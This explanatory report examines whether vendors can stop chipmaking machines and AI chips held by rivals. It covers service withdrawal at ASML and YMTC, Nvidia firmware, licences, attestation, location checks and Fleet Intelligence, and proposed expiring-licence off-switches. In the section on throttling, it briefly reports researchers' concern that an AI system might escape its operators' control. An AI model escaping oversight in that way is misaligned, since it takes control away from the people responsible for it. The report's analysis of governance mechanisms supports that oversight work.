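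YMTC replaced its vendors' parts and machines gradually. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2023 it was working with Chinese equipment makers on substitutes for crucial parts of its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during etching and wear out with use. DigiTimes noted that YMTC still could not obtain some critical components. By September 2024 it was using tools from the Chinese companies AMEC, Naura and Piotech for major production steps, but TechNode reported that it still relied on key machines from Lam and ASML.

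YMTC's experience thus shows that an experienced chipmaker can keep running without its vendors' engineers for much longer than outsiders expect. But the number of layers measures only how advanced a chip is, so YMTC could have matched its rivals' designs while making fewer wafers or throwing more of them away. YMTC may also have kept getting some help, because the rules that Tom's Hardware described applied to memory with 128 layers or more.

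The case also provides little evidence about lithography, since none of the three American companies makes lithography machines. A chuck is hard to make, but a Chinese supplier can probably copy one much more easily than a collector mirror or a DUV lens.

### ASML's DUV machines in China

Chinese fabs had bought about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines by early 2026, according to an estimate that Huxiu (虎嗅网) cites. About 270 of them are NXT:1980is. The estimate counts imports, so the number still running may be lower.

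In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service its best DUV machines in China when the licences expired at the end of that year (SemiWiki's *Huawei, SMIC rely on ASML machines for advanced chipmaking*). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and new parts.

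The Dutch government chose a milder rule. In September it clarified that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for export-controlled machines, including two models the government had just added to the list, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing, and ASML did not expect the change to affect its earnings, the Taipei Times reported.

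Little seems to have stopped as a result. In July 2026 The Economist reported that SMIC and Huawei were using DUV machines to make chips below seven nanometres, and that export controls did not cover most of ASML's older machines, parts and services. 虎嗅网 confirmed in November that Dutch rules still contained no general ban on servicing, although the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would impose one. The machines did not fail by 2025 as predicted, but that prediction assumed a service ban that had not been imposed. DUV machines in China have therefore not yet been tested without vendor service, although people sometimes assume they have passed that test.

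Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, predicted in November 2026 that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand name. He said this had already happened to other equipment makers and that those fabs were still running, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

Fouquet was arguing against a ban that would cost ASML money. In June, to argue that no EUV machine could be working in China, ASML stressed that these machines need ongoing maintenance by its own employees, according to Techzine. Both arguments served ASML's interests, but both could be true. DUV is an older technology that engineers from Nikon and Canon also understand, and there is an active trade in used machines and refurbished parts. No other company sells EUV machines, so there is no comparable pool of outside engineers to maintain them.

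Huxiu (虎嗅网) expects Chinese fabs to keep some DUV machines running with their own teams, stored parts and outside mechanics, but repairing core modules and difficult faults would become steadily harder. Advanced chips would be affected first, because small alignment errors spoil the most wafers there.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the customer's own skill. Suppose that every machine has the same chance each day of a fault that only the vendor can fix, and that such faults come on average every *m* days. Once the vendor has left, each of these faults stops a machine for good. The share of machines still running after *t* days is then

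*S(t) = e^(−t/m)*

If *m* is 30 days, the share of machines still running falls to e^(−3), or 5%, after 90 days. If the customer's technicians learn to fix 80% of the faults that needed the vendor, *m* rises fivefold to 150 days, and 55% of the machines are still running after 90 days. If they can fix 90%, *m* rises to 300 days.

| Faults the customer can fix | *m* | Running after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | After one year |
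|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | almost none |
| 80% | 150 days | 82% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 90% | 300 days | 90% | 74% | 55% | 30% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real machine. In the model, the total production left in the machines equals *m* days at the full rate. A fab with *m* = 30 would make one more month's worth of wafers before its last machine stopped, and a fab with *m* = 150 would make five months' worth, spread over a much longer time.

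Real machines would depart from this curve. Parts that wear out gradually, such as a collector mirror, rarely fail soon after replacement, so a recently serviced group of machines would do better than the curve at first and worse later. Stockpiled spare parts would delay the decline, but many machines could then stop at around the same time when a particular part runs out. In the model, a machine either works or doesn't, but a real one may keep running at half speed or with a rising share of defective chips.

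*m* may also change over time. At YMTC it seems to have risen as Chinese suppliers learned to make replacement parts. In an occupied fab it might fall if the experienced technicians fled or refused to work.

### Taking parts from stopped machines

A fab that cannot buy spare parts can cannibalize its machines, dismantling one to repair others. This works better when the machines fail for different reasons. If every fault destroyed one of five major modules, and the faults fell evenly across them, the first machine to stop would still contain four good modules. Those could repair the next four machines if each had lost a different one. The fab would then lose one machine for every five faults instead of one for every fault, and *m* would in effect be five times as long.

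Cannibalizing stopped machines for parts helps much more with accidental breakdowns than with ordinary wear. If every machine has stopped because its collector mirror wore out, none of them has a usable mirror to salvage.

Taking parts from some machines to keep others running also favours owners of many identical machines. China's 270 or so NXT:1980i machines would make a large reserve of parts if rival companies agreed to share them, and TSMC's EUV machines would make a smaller one. The owner of a single smuggled machine would have no other machine to take parts from.

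Moving a module between machines is difficult even with a good donor. The two machines may be different versions, and the repaired one then needs calibration, one of the tasks for which Chinese fabs depend most on ASML. Broken parts can also be useful. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from fabs and its own factory, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But ASML and its suppliers have the workshops and test equipment to do this, and an isolated fab would have to build its own.

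### Compared with a stop command

A working stop command would halt the machines within minutes. Its advantage over withdrawing service is that it would prevent the production the machines would otherwise have left, which is *m* days' worth in the model. That might be weeks for EUV machines held by an occupier with few skilled helpers. For DUV machines in an established Chinese fab, it could be many months, and YMTC's experience suggests that the fab might find substitutes in that time and never stop completely.

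Withdrawing service is in one respect more certain to take effect than a remote shutdown, because an occupier cannot block it by disconnecting the machines from the network. In a war, ASML's engineers would probably leave and its shipments would probably stop without anyone ordering a shutdown. The engineers could return if it turned out to be a false alarm.

The timing, however, is hard to predict. In the worked example, half of the machines stop within 21 days if the occupier's technicians can fix none of the faults that only the vendor normally fixes, but only after 208 days if they can fix 90% of them. A government planning for a crisis would not know in advance which case was closer, because that would depend on who stayed in the fab and how many parts it had in stock.

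The two methods work best together, because an occupier would find it harder to recover from a stop command without ASML's engineers and parts.

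## Firmware, drivers and licences in today's AI chips

Any control a vendor has over AI chips already in a rival's data centres comes mainly from software, because chips need far less maintenance than chipmaking machines. On an Nvidia data-centre GPU, firmware starts the chip, a driver on the host computer sends it work, and the CUDA libraries provide ready-made routines for AI calculations. Some customers also run a licence server for software that lets several users share a GPU, or use an online service that verifies the chip's identity.

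If Nvidia stopped cooperating with a customer, the customer could lose updates, a feature, or the use of the chip itself. Without updates, the chip would work as before, but it would keep its existing bugs and lack support for newer software. Without a feature such as sharing, the chip could still do ordinary computing. Only the third loss would be a shutdown, because the chip would no longer compute at all.

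### Signed firmware and secure start-up

An Nvidia GPU checks its firmware every time it starts. Nvidia builds a small unchangeable program and a verification key into the chip, and the chip uses them to check the digital signature on the firmware stored on its board. Newer GPUs also contain a control processor, the GSP, which runs further signed firmware that the driver loads. Owners of Nvidia's latest chips, the Blackwell generation, can't disable the GSP firmware on Linux. Those chips work only with the open-source version of Nvidia's Linux driver modules, and Nvidia lists the inability to disable the firmware under that version as a known issue.

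The chip already holds the key for these checks, so it can start up without contacting Nvidia, even in a building with no outside network connection. The checks therefore cannot detect whether Nvidia has stopped dealing with the chip's owner.

Signatures give Nvidia control over any replacement firmware, which has limited Nouveau, a volunteer-built open-source driver for Nvidia cards. Starting with the GTX 900 series in 2014, the cards accepted certain firmware only if Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia eventually released signed files for basic graphics functions, but not the ones needed to raise the clock speed. As a result, many cards using Nouveau ran for years at their low start-up speed, while identical cards using Nvidia's own driver ran normally. An owner who already has working firmware would face this problem only if they needed to change that firmware.

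Nvidia can retire old firmware only with the owner's help. Some chips have rollback protection, so they refuse firmware older than the version already installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have this protection but judges that the current implementation is probably not secure enough for verifying a treaty. Even perfect rollback protection would block old firmware only after the owner had installed something newer. An owner who suspected Nvidia of hiding a lock in an update could keep the old firmware.

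### The driver and CUDA

The driver and the CUDA libraries are files on the owner's disks. Nvidia can refuse to supply new versions or help with faults, but the existing copies continue to work. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, explains that standard CUDA computing needs no licence on a machine that uses whole physical GPUs. Nvidia's refusal would therefore not stop a chip running offline on an old driver.

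Nvidia regularly ends support for old chips, which gives some idea of what losing updates would be like. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2017. V100s still work with CUDA 12, but their owners miss later improvements, and new AI software will gradually stop supporting the chips.

Losing driver updates would affect a rival sooner if it was still acquiring chips, because a new generation of GPUs needs a driver at least as recent as the chip. But Nvidia publishes its drivers for anyone to download. A blacklisted customer could get the files through a third party, and Nvidia could probably do little to stop this except sue.

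### Licences that already expire

Nvidia already uses expiring licences in its virtual GPU software. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a virtual GPU gives it a share of a physical chip. Cloud companies use this to divide one GPU among several customers. The virtual machine gets a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that gets no licence at start-up runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to "an idle level". A machine that had a licence but has lost contact with the server keeps running at full capability for seven days by default. Performance recovers as soon as a valid licence arrives. If Nvidia cut off a cloud company on a Monday, and the refusal worked like a lost connection, virtual machines already running would slow down the following Monday. Any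 that restarted in the meantime would slow down within 20 minutes of restarting.

The schedule is stricter for graphics products such as virtual workstations. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes a default lease of one day. Without a licence, CUDA programs slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours. For some other uses, such as ordinary office applications on a whole GPU, Nvidia relies on the contract alone, and the software does not check for a licence.

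Customers can choose between a licence server in Nvidia's cloud and one on their own premises. The local server hands out licences from a pool the customer has already obtained from Nvidia, and the customer can change the grace period for lost connections. If Nvidia then refused to issue more licences, the refusal would presumably have no effect until the pool needed renewal. Nvidia also offers licences tied to a single machine.

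Another page of Nvidia's documentation describes the company's AI Enterprise package as software that "runs with or without a valid license server connection", and presents the server mainly as a way to count licences. This seems to contradict the licensing page, but it probably applies to the package's applications and not to the virtual-GPU driver, which the licensing page covers much more specifically.

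Either way, the licence lock does not affect the chips that matter most in a race to build advanced AI. Companies that train large models normally give whole GPUs to a single job, and Rafay's account suggests whole GPUs need no licence for standard computing. A cloud company that lost its licences could also stop dividing its chips and rent them out whole. It would lose customers who wanted only a small part of a chip, but it would keep the computing power.

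### Attestation and revoked certificates

Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the software it runs. Its main use is in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the owner of the data centre can't read it. A bank renting a GPU might want this proof before sending customer records to the chip.

The bank's software sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip measures its firmware and driver, then signs the measurements and the random number with a key that only it holds. The software then verifies a chain of five certificates that links this key to Nvidia, checks with Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version.

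Nvidia can interfere at several of these steps. Its certificate service reports a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the response is valid for 24 hours. Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a single chip or of a whole driver version. It can also refuse access to the service, since it announced that users would need an account and a key from 15 August 2025.

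A chip keeps computing after Nvidia revokes its certificate, but it fails attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* then advises the user to replace the device or switch to a driver that Nvidia has not revoked. The customer's own software controls the response to the failure and might block all data from being sent, which would hurt a cloud company whose business depends on confidential computing. A rival training its own models on its own chips does not need attestation.

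A customer that goes offline still depends on Nvidia. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, points out that a program checking the proof locally still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate answers. For isolated sites, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores this information on the customer's premises, but Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says a customer needs an agreement with the company to get it. If the stored answers last only a day, as in Nvidia's example, someone would also have to bring in new ones every day.

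| | What Nvidia can withhold or revoke | What fails | How soon | Does an offline chip notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | New signed versions | Fixes and new functions | Months or years | No |
| Driver and CUDA | New versions and support | Compatibility with newer software and chips | Months or years | No |
| Virtual-GPU licence | New or renewed licences | Sharing a GPU at full speed | 20 minutes after starting without a licence, or 7 days after losing contact | Yes, unless the site has its own licence server |
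| Attestation | Certificates, reference values and access to the service | The chip's proof of what it is | At the next check, or when a stored answer expires | No, but whoever asks for the proof does |

None of these would make a whole, unshared GPU stop computing. That is consistent with Nvidia's public statement that its GPUs have no kill switches, although a manual would be unlikely to document a secret one.

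AMD has even less to withhold. ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is mostly open source, so a customer that AMD cut off could keep repairing and adapting it. Sharing an AMD GPU does not require a licence server like Nvidia's, but AMD's firmware is signed and closed. Huawei supplies the firmware and drivers for its Ascend chips, along with CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. Foreign buyers of Ascend chips would depend on Huawei much as Chinese buyers of GPUs depend on Nvidia.

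### How long the mining limiter held

Nvidia once tried to restrict what owners could do with chips they had bought. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware performed a secure handshake to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

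The limiter on the RTX 3060 held for about three weeks, until Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that lifted it on some cards. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May 2021 the company began selling other models with a stronger limiter. Developers of mining software recovered about 70% of the full speed within about three months, and all of it after a year, in May 2022. Ethereum ended mining that September, which removed the reason for the limiter.

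A lock on AI chips might hold longer than the mining limiter did. The limiter had to slow down one kind of calculation without affecting games, while a lock that stopped the whole chip would not have to distinguish between workloads. Data-centre GPUs also have better protection than gaming cards did in 2021. But a state that had lost its computing power would have far more money than the developers of mining software, and a stronger motive to break the lock. A vendor could also release a signed driver that disables the lock by accident, as happened with the limiter, and could not recall the file once people had copies.

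Even a lock that lasted three months could be useful in a short crisis. But Nvidia installed the limiter before it sold the cards, and it could not have sent the same lock to cards that were already offline and running older software.

### How location checks work

A vendor that wants to act against chips in one country has to know which chips are there. GPUs have no satellite navigation receivers, and satellite signals would hardly reach them inside a data centre. The usual proposal for locating a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message.

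*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the procedure. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance *d* from the server is

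*d = ½ × v × t*

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time until the reply arrives. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres. Several landmarks each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Some methods also use records of past delays to find the most likely place within that area.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The check can therefore prove that the chip is not in China, but can't show which building it is in. In northern Vietnam, which is much closer to the border, the reply would have to come within about a millisecond to prove the same thing.

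A slow reply proves much less, because indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing time can all make the chip seem further away than it is. The owner can also add a delay on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls delay "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest host can lengthen it but cannot shorten it below the signal's true travel time. A regulator should therefore ask for proof that chips are in a permitted place, and treat a missing or slow reply as a reason to investigate.

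Accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. In the same paper's tests, the method placed a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, within 44 kilometres. Using 167 landmarks, it placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify most countries but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give a much more precise location.

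Timing alone also doesn't show which chip answered. A computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Attestation helps because only the real chip can sign the challenge, and forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen would take extra time. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could sign from anywhere, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends stronger physical protection for the key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* adds another identifier, a map of tiny timing differences between the parts of each chip, which would be hard to imitate.

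Such a system would need landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs and new or updated software on the chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Chips that smugglers have already taken offline would never receive that software.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the software measured delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their GPUs, and said it could not change how a GPU was configured.

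The American chip industry opposed making such tracking compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a US bill on locating exported AI chips, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In May Nvidia made its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, then gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the bill's measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia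 did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, and his is the only account of those conversations. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia had already built a tool with some of the same functions. It is unclear exactly what the representatives thought was feasible, because the bill as drafted would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, and the first two need little new technology. Foster did not claim that Nvidia had said it could switch chips off. He plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

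On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would continue to inspect customers' sites.

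Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time, with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about to face questions in Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Customers may also have reason to accept the tool. In an interview in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, called the new American rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

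Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had delivered about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the 100,000 chips covered by Fleet Intelligence are roughly 1% of the total, or less counting 2026 deliveries. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports and whether it can disable a chip

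Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program, or agent, on each host computer and a service in Nvidia's cloud that collects the agent's data. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends, including each GPU's serial number, its firmware, driver and CUDA versions, and the host's private and public IP addresses. The agent also regularly sends measurements such as clock speeds, temperatures, memory use and errors. Nvidia could learn from this how heavily a customer uses its chips, but the list does not include the customer's models or data.

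The evidence of location is weaker than Nvidia's announcement might suggest. A public internet address shows where a machine's traffic enters the internet, which may be far from the machine. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators themselves assign their computers to "compute zones" such as data centres or countries. Reuters' sources described measurements of delay, which would be harder to fake. The announcement did not explain which of these the auditors would rely on.

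On Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, the agent also runs a daily attestation check, which confirms that the GPU is authentic and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Nvidia doesn't support this check on older chips such as the H100, so an auditor would have to rely on the serial number the agent reports. None of the data shows who is using a chip over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia without the GPU's location looking suspicious.

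Fleet Intelligence apparently cannot disable anything. Nvidia's *Usage* documents commands for scanning the hardware, reporting data, and enrolling or removing a machine, but none for stopping or slowing a GPU. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent's operations as read-only in the documentation that comes with its source code. Outside programmers can check this claim because the code is public, which makes it much stronger than an ordinary company assurance. Tom's Hardware concluded that if Nvidia used the tool to find smuggled GPUs in China, it could not switch them off.

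A future version could in principle add a stop command, but the operator would have to install it, and people reading the public code would probably notice. In the current version, the operator can remove a machine from the service with a single command, or use a mode that saves the data to local files at sites without a network connection. The GPU keeps computing in both cases.

Smugglers would not install the agent, so the requirement works mainly by revealing which chips have gone missing. If a neocloud bought 10,000 GPUs and only 7,000 reported, Nvidia or BIS would know where to send an inspector. Nvidia could then refuse to sell that company more chips, but the missing 3,000 would keep running.

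## Chip designs that stop without renewed permission

GPUs that disappear from Fleet Intelligence keep running because they need nothing more from Nvidia. To stop such chips, a vendor would have to design them to need regular approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls refusing to renew a licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop command. Petrie favours expiring permissions for the same reason.

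A chip with an expiring licence stops if no new licence arrives, so its owner can't keep it running by unplugging the network cable. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing.

Petrie has proposed two versions of offline licensing. The 2024 version, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, runs in a chip's firmware. The 2025 version, the embedded off-switch, is part of the processor's circuitry.

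### One cycle of permission

Both versions use digital signatures. The authorizer, which could be a regulator or a group of governments, signs licences with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them, so someone who took the chip apart wouldn't learn how to make licences.

In the embedded version, the cycle starts when a security block, a small circuit inside the chip, generates a 128-bit random number. The owner sends this number to the authorizer, either over a network or on a storage device carried out of the building. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that number, and the owner brings the licence back to the chip.

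The block then checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence matches the number it produced. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when none is left, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

The random number prevents owners from using a licence twice. For example, a block might produce the number 4719 and receive a licence for it. Next time it might produce 8052, and the old licence would fail. The actual numbers are much longer, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

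Each block has to control something the chip cannot do without. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If enough of these switches stopped, the chip could not finish a calculation correctly.

Because every block needs its own licence, the authorizer would have to sign two billion licences a day in Petrie's calculation, which assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists licensing at the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question. In isolated data centres, the random numbers have to leave the building, and operators might fear that the files also carry secrets out.

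### The firmware and embedded designs compared

In the firmware design, the chip looks for an unused licence when it starts up. Each licence has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it used. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

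*10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days*

For this, the chip needs firmware signature checks, rollback protection, and permanent memory that the owner can't easily change, where it records the licences it has used. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has all three, but could not tell how much of the permanent memory was free. A chip without such memory could instead send the authorizer a random number whenever it started, much as in the embedded design.

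Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a prototype of the lock in three months and a more robust version in six. He estimated that within about a year, it could include the lock in new chips and add it to chips it had already sold with a firmware update. He thought the lock would probably be simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter.

Chips already sold would get the lock only if their owners installed the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to do so, or make it a condition of buying more chips. That might persuade a cloud company in an allied country. A government that expects to be cut off has little reason to lock chips that already run without a licence, but it might accept the lock on new chips it could not otherwise buy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed starting with such exports, using early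 firmware licences for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion (CNAS, 2024).

The embedded design works only in new chips, but it avoids relying on a single check. Petrie would spread thousands of blocks across the processor, so that an owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the calculations around them, and then do the same on every other chip. He puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

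*(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80 billion = 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%*

Even if each block were ten times as large, the total would be only 5%. Fitting the blocks into a chip's layout could be harder than finding room for them. Petrie also acknowledges that a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded design (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the lock? | In the firmware | In thousands of circuits across the processor |
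| Which chips can have it? | New chips, and suitable older ones if the owner installs it | New chips only |
| What is a licence tied to? | One chip and a serial number | A random number from one block |
| What happens after a restart? | The chip loses the rest of its licence but can start another that the owner has stored | The chip stops until new licences arrive |
| How soon could it be ready? | Within about a year, by Petrie's estimate | After years of design and manufacturing |

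### How quickly the chips would stop

Suppose that the chips in a data centre have 14-day licences and renew them on staggered dates, so that one fourteenth of the chips renew each day. If the authorizer stops signing, the share of chips still running after *t* days is

*S(t) = 1 − t/14*

Half of the chips stop by day 7 and all of them by day 14. The average chip runs for another seven days, so the owner still gets a week's worth of the data centre's full output.

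Restarts would speed up the shutdown under the embedded design. A chip loses its allowance when it loses power, so any chip that restarts after the authorizer has stopped signing is immediately unusable. A power cut on day 3 would stop the whole data centre, when 79% of the chips would otherwise still be running. The owner would try to keep every chip powered, but large clusters regularly have faults that require a restart.

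Under the firmware design, the owner could prepare for a cutoff by saving licences. With four unused 14-day licences for each chip, the data centre could run for about two months after the authorizer stopped signing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that regulators ask for cryptographic proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Under the embedded design, an owner could not store licences for use after a restart, because each licence works only for a block's current random number. But the owner might try to renew early. If every chip topped up its allowance to 14 days each day, none would stop until 13 days after renewals ended, and then all would stop within a day. The authorizer would have to limit how much allowance it granted in advance.

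Both designs measure use instead of calendar time, so a "14-day" licence allows 14 days' worth of continuous work. A rival could leave some chips idle and save their allowance for its most urgent projects. It would get no more work out of the chips in total, but some could still run months later.

Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner. If each licence lasted 12 hours, as Petrie's figure of two licences a day would imply, every chip would stop within 12 hours of the last renewal. If each lasted three months, about half the chips would still be running after six weeks. But short licences leave little time to deal with a broken connection, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days. An authorizer that used shorter licences to prepare for a sudden crisis would have to accept more accidental stoppages in the years before it.

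### How far the designs are from production

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), the most systematic assessment of these ideas, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Export controls and data centre inspections are rated "currently deployable". Embedded off-switches are in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but no working prototype exists.

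Disabling chips remotely by withholding licences gets the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative because countries that import chips would resist giving so much power to the few countries that produce them. The ratings rest on published work, so a chipmaker could be further along in private. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

Ansari expects development to take between 18 months and 4 years, and widespread deployment another 4 years, based on figures from the January 2024 CNAS report. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie estimates two to four years for a hardware version but cites the same report, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other.

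Replacement could be faster if the world's computing capacity keeps tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. At that rate, if every new chip contained the lock, two thirds of all capacity would have it after one year. But every chip designer would have to take part, and Huawei would have no reason to put an American lock in its chips. A rival could also keep using its older chips.

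Engineers might be able to add a lock to some existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a sealed, tamper-proof case that holds the AI chip and a second processor, which monitors everything going in and out and can enforce rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would require physical access to every chip, which a hostile owner would be very unlikely to allow.

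Nobody has shown that any of these locks could withstand a government that has the chips in its own laboratories. Ansari considers the 40,000 transistors per block a tight limit once designers add protection against physical attacks. The sealed case is easier to protect, but it relies on a single processor.

Ansari argues that the locks don't need to be unbreakable. For companies and criminal groups, breaking a lock only has to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. The standard for states suits a treaty whose members want to avoid getting caught. In an open conflict, a rival would not care about leaving traces, so the locks' effectiveness would depend on how many chips the rival could unlock each week. Ansari thinks that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one at a time, and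 considers a weakness hidden during design or manufacturing more dangerous because it would affect a whole production run.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

A chip without a valid licence could also run slowly instead of halting. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already has a related programme, On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

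Ma, Forzani and colleagues (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026) object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and restricted different parts of its memory system. Shrinking one cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while a language model was processing its prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating its answer. Making the same cache slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

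These tests covered the use of finished models, so they don't show how much the same restrictions would slow training. Even after an 80% cut, a rival with 100,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 20,000, compared with 1,000 under the RAND scheme.

Ma and colleagues mainly worry about an AI system escaping its operators' control, and they leave open what would trigger the slowdown. They discuss using a signed message from an outside authority, but acknowledge that an adversary might try to block it. To work against a rival, the slowdown would have to begin when a licence expired.

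Another compromise would be to let unlicensed chips do only certain kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing small clusters to operate, along with models that authorities have approved as safe. A university or hospital could then keep using its chips during a dispute between governments. A rival could keep using its approved models, but it would struggle to train new ones. Mistakes in these exceptions would be hard to correct, because nobody could force owners to install a stricter version.

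### Nvidia's case against kill switches

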